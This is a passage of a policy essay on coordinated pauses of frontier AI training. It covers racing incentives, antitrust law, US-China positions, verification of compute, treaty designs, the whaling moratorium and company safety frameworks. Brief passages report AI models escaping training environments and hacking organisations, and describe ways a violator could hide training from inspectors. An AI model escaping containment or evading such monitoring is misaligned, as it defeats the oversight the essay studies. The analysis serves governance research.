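B would have to detect cheating sooner if a month of secret training could give A a lasting lead. A fixed end date is also a weakness, because A could start cheating too late for B to respond before the pause ends. If the pause instead lasts until the firms meet a condition, A does not know when it could safely start cheating.

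Karnofsky does not think the prisoner's dilemma fits the industry. He writes that some companies not far behind the leaders, which he doesn't name, would see a lone pause as an opportunity. A firm that ignores the danger altogether would get 10 if both continued and 8 if both stopped, so it would choose the race even if it were certain that its rival would stop. Monitoring such a firm would not change its choice, but a government penalty of more than 8 for continuing would.

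### Safeguards, shareholders and faster rivals

Anthropic declined to follow OpenAI's pause in August 2026, citing its safeguards rather than competition. An if-then rule would not have required it to stop if those safeguards were good enough, but Anthropic was judging them itself. On August 4, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, had said in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026) that models from both companies had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. Gottheimer is not a technical investigator, and earlier escapes do not prove that later safeguards were inadequate, but they give outsiders a reason to ask for evidence beyond the company's own assessment.

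A pause can be worth much less to a company's shareholders than to the world. In the invented Kestrel example, a six-month pause cut the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points, which was worth $400 billion to the world on average. Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much on their shares, so the same cut in risk is worth at most $20 billion to them as investors. They would oppose a pause that cost the company $50 billion, even if the benefit to the world far exceeded the cost.

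Customers may leave if a competitor launches something better during the pause. A pause need not take away the models they already use, and Anthropic promised in 2023 that its partners would keep their existing models while it paused. OpenAI's short stops did not visibly drive customers away, judging by the demand for Astra that September, but they are weak evidence of what a six-month pause would do.

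Companies also have some control over how much a delay would hurt them. A company that keeps cash in reserve and warns investors that it may pause can afford to stop for longer than one that has promised uninterrupted growth. Anthropic's promise to plan its finances for a pause does not appear among the governance commitments in version 3.0.

The faster its rivals move, the less time a leader can pause without losing its lead. A rival six months behind would catch up during a six-month pause if it moved at the leader's usual pace, or in three months if it moved twice as fast. Early in 2026, a commenter on Zvi's post cited estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's company, was three to seven months behind the leaders. By November, Anthropic may have been the rival that others had most reason to worry about, since METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A company that speeds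 up because it fears its competitors gives them the same reason to refuse to stop.

### Three proposals for stopping together

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme for coordinated pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Developers then investigate the dangerous capability, reduce the risk, and resume work once the models meet the scheme's safety thresholds.

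Alaga and Schuett offer several versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, each company faces public pressure but decides for itself whether to pause. In a middle version, each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In a stricter one, the companies sign an agreement with one another.

If Kestrel's developer had belonged to such a scheme, its competitor two months behind would also have had to stop work on any similar model. That would remove most of the penalty for stopping first. But the companies would need to agree on what counts as similar, and each would have to accept that another company's test result could halt its own training.

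In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that people should have a way to slow frontier development or halt it temporarily. Anthropic promised to help build systems that would let developers check whether others had really stopped. If those systems existed, it expected to slow down or pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Headlines presented this as a call for a pause, which is more than Anthropic asked for.

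"Expect" is weaker than the "commit" of 2023, and the conditions are demanding. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* responded that this would be an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic acknowledged that one laboratory could pause immediately, but thought this would achieve much less because it would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion needed.

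"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement of July 28, 2026, asks the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional tools countries would need to control how fast automated AI research advances. The reason it gives is that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It does not ask any company to stop, and it does not name a threshold, date or length for any slowdown. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text.

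This modesty helped the statement gather support, because people could sign it whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or might never be necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Amodei and Pachocki were among those who signed. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Zvi quotes a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of those at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. He noticed that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. That absence matters because a shared commitment to pause would need the companies that did not sign at least as much as those that did.

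Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the statement understated the danger. He objected that the signatories wrote of "emerging risks" and security measures when many of them fear something far worse, which security measures would not contain. Zvi agreed that the wording was deliberately vague but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. Because the wording is vague and leaves the first step to the government, a company can sincerely endorse the statement and keep training at full speed.

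### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output usually belong to this group, because competitors that jointly cut production can raise prices.

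In a coordinated pause, competitors likewise agree not to develop or release products for a time, which leaves customers with fewer to choose from. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, concludes that a formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. The version with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company would still reduce its output because another failed a test. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little legal risk because there is no agreement to challenge.

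The law therefore most hinders the measures that would work best. In the two-firm game, the firms escape the race by each stopping only if the other does, watching for cheating, and responding to it. A prosecutor could use each of these measures as evidence of an agreement and its terms.

A safety motive might not make the agreement legal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because an AI disaster would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider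 years of litigation, triple damages, class actions by customers, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if the federal government approved.

Competitors may lawfully lobby the government together, a freedom the Supreme Court has protected since 1961. This is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic could both endorse "Pacing the Frontier" with far less legal risk than signing a pause agreement would carry. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on the companies to work together to pace the frontier, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But encouragement from officials does not change federal law, so it cannot remove the legal risk of a pause agreement.

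The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty. They have opened an inquiry into how to treat collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that new guidelines explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. Guidelines would make a federal case less likely, but private plaintiffs and the states could still sue. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion, and prefers a narrow one with conditions. A narrow exemption might, for example, let companies share failed test results and the dates they stop and restart, but not prices or product plans.

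The surest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at a stated threshold. Companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, so the statute would largely remove the antitrust problem. It would also largely remove the disadvantage of stopping first, at least among the companies it covers. The limits on capability growth in the proposed SAFE AI Act could work this way if officials imposed them directly instead of leaving companies to negotiate them among themselves. But Congress can't order a Chinese developer to stop training in China, and Anthropic's offer to pause depends on laboratories in more than one country doing the same.

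## Why states object, and what verification can offer

Congress could make every American developer stop at the same threshold, but countries would then object to stopping before their rivals, just as firms object to stopping before their competitors. Officials in both Washington and Beijing have spoken against slowing down. Inspections could ease each side's fear that the other would cheat, but they would not answer all their objections.

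### The fear of losing the lead

On September 8, 2026, a week after OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical level, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He suggested the same day that if China won the AI race, even the large US defence budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* also links his remarks to a commercial worry that Chinese models nearly as powerful as American ones sell for a fraction of the price.

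Some Chinese commentators fear the reverse. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, accused Washington of militarising AI and said China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

A government that thinks this way will demand very good verification. If it considers foreign dominance exactly as bad as an AI disaster, it should accept a mutual pause only when the pause lowers the chance of disaster by more than it raises the chance of foreign dominance. In the invented Kestrel example, a six-month pause cut the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points, so the government should refuse if it thinks the pause would give its rival more than a 2 percent chance of gaining dominance by cheating.

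Bessent was also predicting what China would do, and Chinese statements only partly support him. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman and Musk agreed, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The next day he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). He neither offered to join a pause nor ruled one out in these answers.

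Three senior Chinese researchers at a forum in Hong Kong took positions that leave little room for a general slowdown and somewhat more for a narrow stop that follows a test result. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which comes close to a capability threshold. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with compulsory reporting of incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays these remarks from a South China Morning Post report.

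### Rank, secrets and foreign control

Chinese critics also suspect that American companies want to slow everyone down while they are ahead. The state-backed Global Times wrote that Amodei's essay was really meant to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) relays a similar suspicion that a pause would raise barriers for newcomers and prolong Anthropic's advantage.

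Whether a limit preserves the current ranking of countries depends on its design. A ban on all new training would keep every country where it is. A cap at a fixed level would stop the leader but let other countries catch up, ending its advantage in capability. American officials therefore have more reason to fear a fixed cap, while Chinese officials have more reason to fear a total ban. Even under a fixed cap, a country with more chips could run more copies of an equally good model, so it would keep some of its economic advantage.

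Countries without a frontier developer have different interests. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Many poorer countries want access to AI, and China has courted them. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July, Asia Times (2026) reports. President Xi Jinping has warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). A pause that left existing models in use would take nothing from these countries, but they might fear that a temporary limit on what they could build would become permanent.

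Some states are already subject to American controls they had no vote on. On November 15, Singapore and eight other countries, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, joined the United States in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. A day later, Washington announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore.

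An inspector who can see what a training run does may also learn how to copy it. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections in the nuclear test talks partly because it considered them a cover for spying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concedes that verifying it could leak sensitive information. Military work makes this problem worse. In May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, and the Fudan researchers expect such arrangements to make governance harder.

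At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle AI, though he added that its bad elements needed careful management. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, so a treaty run by a UN agency would meet its demand but not Trump's.

The US and China have been willing to deal with each other directly on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In November, Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting,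 he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. These steps don't limit training, and by December it was unclear whether the incident channel was working. But exchanging test methods could be a useful start, because the two countries can't use one test result to trigger a joint pause until they agree on how to test.

### Would American limits slow China too?

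The AI Futures Project answers Bessent by arguing that a US slowdown would also slow China. Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, and they use methods that American researchers discovered. If American companies had weaker models and methods, Chinese companies would have less worth copying or stealing.

The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the lead is measured in months of progress at the American pace, this implies that China would be advancing at one-third to two-thirds of that pace (4/12 to 8/12). Scher and colleagues expected that the United States could pause for only about six months before losing its lead. The six-month pause in the Kestrel example would therefore use up the whole lead under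 their estimate, and about half of it under the AI Futures Project's.

On the day Bessent ruled out a pause, the FBI and two other US agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Bessent told a House committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal" (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). That complaint weakens his case against a pause, because the more Chinese developers depend on American models, the more an American pause would slow them. But the number of tokens does not show how much of their progress came from copying.

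There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. A pause in training would leave American products on sale, so Chinese companies could keep distilling the current models. They have also published open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Those models would remain a strong starting point even if every American company stopped. Chinese factories also make AI chips, and the more they produce, the less American export controls can hold Chinese developers back.

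Chinese developers still seem to rely partly on American chips, which they have been renting in other countries' data centres instead of importing. On November 16 the United States announced a rule to close this route, and it took effect three days later. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

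Neither the rule nor China's protest shows how much Chinese developers would lose without this access. Suppose one of them trains a major model every eight months and does half of the computation on rented American chips. If it lost those chips and could not replace them, its next model would take 16 months. If it had done only a tenth of the computation on them, the next model would take about nine months.

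Dependence on American chips supports the AI Futures Project's argument only as long as the US government keeps its chip controls. Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If the United States paused training but loosened those controls, it could lose much of the extra time it was counting on.

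Racing also might not protect the American lead, because US companies can't reliably keep a foreign government from stealing their weights. China might steal a far more capable model almost as soon as a US company built it. The AI Futures Project thinks that pausing while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead once models become superhuman. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. But US officials would have to learn of China's progress in time, and public releases would not reveal a secret project.

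### How inspectors would check a pause

The Fudan researchers doubt that anyone could verify a pause. They point out that missile silos are visible, but a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre, and that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also develop AI. Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

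The first step would be to find those chips. Scher and colleagues want intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to combine supply-chain records, compulsory reports, electricity data, surprise inspections and tips from insiders. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it builds about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each. But companies already own a large stock of chips that nobody monitors well. The AI Futures Project calls chips outside an agreement's monitoring "dark compute".

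Agencies are much more likely to find a large hidden site than a small one. Suppose each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. A site with 100,000 chips would draw 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone who can see electricity records or satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips would draw 1.5 megawatts, less than many factories, but could still complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 12 days.

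Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether the owner is training a new model or running an existing one. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips answering users' questions can work in smaller groups. An inspector could measure this traffic with a network tap, a device attached to the cables between computers. Governments could also restrict the connections so that the computers could serve customers but not train a large model together. The AI Futures Project recommends developing this "inference-only" conversion in advance. Without it, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips at the start of a pause.

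Reinforcement learning is harder to spot, because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use. A violator could run the attempts on declared machines and send the records to a hidden site, which would need fewer chips because it would only adjust the weights. Inspectors would also have to check what leaves a data centre.

Software can provide some of this evidence without exposing everything to an inspector. Some chips already have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about the program it is running. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a fact about a calculation without revealing the data, but producing one takes far more computation than the calculation itself. The AI Futures Project thinks a company would struggle to defeat such tools without tampering with its machines. A government can tamper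 with machines, or with chips before their delivery, so an international agreement would need more tamper-resistant hardware, which engineers still have to develop.

Human inspectors can notice what remote instruments miss, such as an extra cable or a room missing from the plans. They can also compare a company's records with its equipment. METR already has access similar to an employee's at Anthropic, so this kind of auditing already happens within one country. It would be much harder for Washington and Beijing to agree on whom to admit. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors, because people can shut an AI down and wipe its memory after an inspection. This might protect secrets, but each side would have to trust that the other had not built a bias or a hidden channel into the auditor.

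None of these inspections would reliably reveal a few researchers improving training methods on a small number of chips. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose interviewing staff and relying on whistleblowers. Interviews can expose contradictions between people's accounts, or show that leading researchers have disappeared from their usual jobs. But loyal or frightened staff may lie, and a government could divide the work so that few people understood its purpose.

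Legal protection strongly affects whether people come forward. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18 percent. Domestic laws can protect an American whistleblower from dismissal, but someone who exposes a state project may need asylum. In 2002 the UN Security Council authorised weapons inspectors to interview Iraqis abroad and help their families leave.

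Several imperfect methods can work well together. If chip tracking, network monitoring and human sources each had a 20 percent chance of finding a secret project in any month, one method alone would have about a 26 percent chance of missing it for six months. All three together would have about a 1.8 percent chance, just below the 2 percent limit of the government that considers foreign dominance as bad as an AI disaster. But this assumes the methods fail independently, and a competent government would try to hide its chips, traffic and staff together.

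### Three designs for an international limit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop the development of superintelligence until people could build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first executive council. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing AI.

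These limits are low. At the earlier rate of 10^15 operations a second, and an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $830,000. The smallest run that needs monitoring costs about $8,300. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 operations and would have exceeded the upper limit. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and because better methods will let developers do more with the same amount.

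The second reason also explains why they would restrict some research. If a dangerous model needs 10^27 operations today, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would take about 32 years to train it, so inspectors could miss the site without much harm. If methods became 3 times as efficient each year, the model would need 27 times less computation after three years, and the same site could train it in about 14 months. Banning research would slow this improvement, but it would require governments to police ideas as well as chips and would burden scientists in every participating country.

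Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would have large downsides, including lost benefits, losses for industry, the end of the US lead and some risk of strengthening authoritarian rule. They would sanction countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt superintelligence projects. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

"AI 2040: Plan A", the AI Futures Project's scenario, proposes a shorter initial stop followed by supervised progress. The United States and China declare their AI chips and halt all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. If one country objects to another's research, they can discuss a ban. They stop again later, when AI matches the best human experts,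 for a long period of alignment work.

Plan A addresses the problem of secrecy by disclosing much of what is now secret. This makes cheating easier to recognise and gives companies less reason to race, since their competitors can use whatever they discover. The United States would probably give up more secrets than China because it is ahead. Publishing algorithms would also help any covert project, which is one reason the plan keeps the weights of frontier models private.

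The two countries would keep building data centres, so a collapse of the agreement could release an enormous overhang of computing power. To prevent this, China would put new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. If the agreement failed, each country could try to seize its rival's machines, and the owner would destroy them first. The plan's name for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". It is the hardest part of the plan to imagine a president accepting, because both governments would have to leave extremely valuable property within a rival's reach.

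A third design sets the cap by breakout time, the time a violator would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used this idea. It limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. It also limited Iran's stockpile and centrifuges, so that together the limits would keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. For AI, this kind of cap would limit both the best model anyone could keep and the number of chips anyone could hold, and officials would lower it if better training methods leaked.

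| | Draft agreement | Plan A | Breakout-time cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments limit | Computation per training run, and some research | At first all new training, later whatever they agree to ban | The best permitted model and the number of chips |
| What inspectors check most closely | Chips and their use | Declared chips and published research | How quickly a violator could reach the danger point |
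| What the leading country gives up | Its lead | Many of its secret methods | Possibly its newest models |
| Who can change the limit | An executive council, at first the United States and China | The participating countries | An authority with power to lower it quickly |

The draft agreement and Plan A both begin with the United States and China, which might suit Trump better than a UN agency would. But starting with only two countries would disappoint other governments that want an early say. Scher and colleagues expect the council to add other powerful states over time.

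### Why the cap must sit below the danger point

An international cap has to leave enough time to catch and stop a violator. Suppose, as before, that a model is dangerous at a score of 50 and training adds 5 points a month. Inspectors need four months to discover a secret run, and governments need two more to stop it. A violator who starts at the cap gains 30 points in those six months, so the cap can't be higher than 20. If governments set it at 45 because a model at 45 is harmless, a violator reaches 50 in one month.

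AI that helps with research widens the necessary gap. Suppose progress doubles in speed with every 10 points, from 2.5 points a month between 10 and 20 to 20 points a month between 40 and 50. A violator starting at 20 would then need 2 months to reach 30, 1 month to reach 40 and half a month to reach 50, a total of three and a half months instead of six. To restore the six months, governments would have to lower the cap to about 14.

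Plan A pauses later, much closer to the point of danger. Its default forecast has only two months between AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything and superintelligence. A covert project with fewer chips would take longer, but inspectors who needed six months could easily be too late. Plan A therefore depends heavily on inspectors seeing research as it happens and on being able to destroy the machines.

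Forecasts of AI progress are also poor, so a cautious government would aim for a longer breakout time than it needed. If it wanted at least one year and thought its estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, it would set the cap so that the estimated breakout time was three years.

Existing models may already be too advanced for a three-year breakout time. Suppose the best closed models are 18 months from the danger point and the best open-weight models are 7 months behind them. If progress is steady, deleting every closed model would extend the breakout time to about 25 months. Governments could not gain more by deleting models, because people around the world already have copies of the open ones. To reach three years, they would also have to limit chips or research.

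Faster inspections could allow a higher cap. In the steady example, cutting the time to detect and stop a violation from six months to two would raise the highest safe cap from 20 to 40. Governments would then have to stop fewer models, and the leading country would give up less by joining. Governments that don't trust one another need a much larger buffer than a developer that tests its own model every two weeks does, so an international cap would have to stop training well before most companies' own rules would.

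## How exemptions and opt-outs shrink a common limit

A cap set far below the danger point places heavy demands on the governments that join it, and negotiators can win more signatures by exempting some of them from some duties. An opt-out is a provision that lets a party sign a common rule without being bound by all or part of it. The international ban on commercial whaling has had several opt-outs since 1982, long enough for their effect on the limit to be visible.

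### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, which works under a 1946 treaty, sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority. In July 1982 its members voted to cut all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Twenty-five countries voted in favour, many of which no longer hunted whales, and the seven that voted against were all whaling countries.

Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* explains that any member that objects to a decision within 90 days is exempt from it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union used this rule. Article VIII of the treaty also lets each government issue its own permits to kill as many whales as it thinks fit for scientific research. Permit holders must process the whales as far as practicable, so the meat can be sold.

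Norway kept its objection. It stopped commercial whaling for a few years, resumed in 1993, and landed 736 minke whales in 2014.

Japan objected to the international whaling ban. The United States threatened to cut Japanese fleets' access to fish in American waters, and EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* records that foreign pressure gradually forced Japan to withdraw its objection. By the end of 1987 Japan was hunting minke whales in the Antarctic under research permits, and shops and restaurants sold the meat. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2014 that the programme then running was not for the purposes of scientific research. The judges noted that it had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005, and that Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on them. Japan ended that programme and started another with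 a target of 333 Antarctic minkes a season. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission, gave up Antarctic whaling and began hunting commercially in its own waters.

Iceland voted against the ban but did not object in time, so the ban applied to it. It hunted under research permits until 1989 and left the commission in 1992. Ten years later it rejoined with a reservation stating that it did not accept the ban, and it resumed commercial whaling in 2006. According to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, Norway's objection and Iceland's reservation allow the two countries to hunt despite the ban.

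The case that the whaling ban failed rests on Japan, Norway and Iceland. EIA (2024), a campaign group, counts more than 44,000 whales that the three countries killed between 1986 and August 2024, or over 1,100 a year. Statista puts the worldwide catch in 2023 at 1,213. Indigenous hunters, whom the ban exempts, took 369 of these. Countries outside the commission took another 294, and the remaining 550 were killed under objections or reservations, or in breach of the rules. So about 70 percent of the whales killed that year were ones the ban was meant to protect.

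The same figures also support the case that the ban worked. The catch fell by 82 percent from 6,718 whales in the mid-1980s. Of the seven countries that voted against the ban, Brazil, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union ended their commercial hunts within about five years, although two of them had filed formal objections. EIA, which wants the remaining whaling stopped, credits the ban with saving several species from extinction.

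Some of that fall would have happened without the moratorium. Whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year in the early 1960s, but by 1982 whales were scarce and demand was falling. The commission had also protected blue and humpback whales in the 1960s. But without a ban, whalers could have expanded again as the stocks recovered, and mostly they did not. The moratorium looks like a real success despite its exemptions and opt-outs. Whether exemptions of that size matter depends on what they allow, and killing a few hundred minke whales does not undo the recovery of the rest.

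### The clause in OpenAI's framework

AI companies have also included exemptions in their own safety policies. Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may lower the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

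The last condition is weak. If a rival's safeguards stop 60 percent of attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 99 percent, OpenAI could drop to 61 percent and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with the same clause could then use the laxer of the two as its baseline.

The condition about overall risk is much stronger if OpenAI applies it honestly, though its strength depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use the least protected model available, so once a careless rival has released one, OpenAI's extra safeguards may stop very few attacks. The condition is stronger when the danger is a model escaping, because a rival's badly contained model doesn't make OpenAI's any safer.

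Suppose each of five developers has a 1 percent chance a year of a disastrous escape, and one of them becomes careless, which raises its chance to 5 percent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.99⁴, or about 8.7 percent. If a second developer relaxes to 4 percent, still better than the careless one, the combined chance rises to about 11.5 percent. If all four of the others relax to 4 percent, it rises to about 19 percent. A company that took the condition seriously could therefore use the clause for misuse, but hardly ever for containment.

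OpenAI makes all these judgments itself. Its Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework applies none of the three conditions to that step.

The clause may not last. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the rewriting had begun. But OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework on September 1, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

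OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under its release rule, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, whatever its rivals have done. The legal duties would remain even if OpenAI loosened its own framework in response to a competitor.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

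OpenAI starts with a duty that a rival's carelessness can loosen. Anthropic has withdrawn its general promise to pause. Appendix A of its policy instead lists situations in which rivals' progress or safeguards create a duty for Anthropic.

In two of the scenarios, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed. In the first, it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match them. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost,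 Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

Neither duty to delay applies in a close race where one rival is careless. Anthropic described this situation as likely when it rewrote the policy, and it is also the situation in which a pause would hurt the company most.

The standard of evidence also makes a pause less likely. A "cannot rule out" threshold stops training when there is doubt, but Appendix A lets it continue, because Anthropic's obligations apply only once it is confident about its competitors. Suppose it has four rivals at the frontier, and each has an 80 percent chance of giving it strong evidence of good safeguards. If those chances are independent, all four will do so only about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgment.

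"Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated research, so changing that threshold changes when these commitments apply. In version 3.4, released in July 2026, Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if the company estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI. An earlier revision, in April, added that the company may consider pausing in situations Appendix A does not cover.

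Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but this did not settle whether any duty had begun. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that according to a safety document dated the day before, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the announcement concerned the company's expected pace of progress and the document concerned one model. But Appendix A applies only if the company has a highly capable model or is about to develop one, and Anthropic had not said which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. It wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

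The policy includes some checks. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate body of trustees, as well as the chief executive, must approve the risk report. If a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that outsiders would need, at least one external reviewer must see the fuller version and publish comments. A reviewer could expose a weak argument but could not stop a training run. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action that rests on trust.

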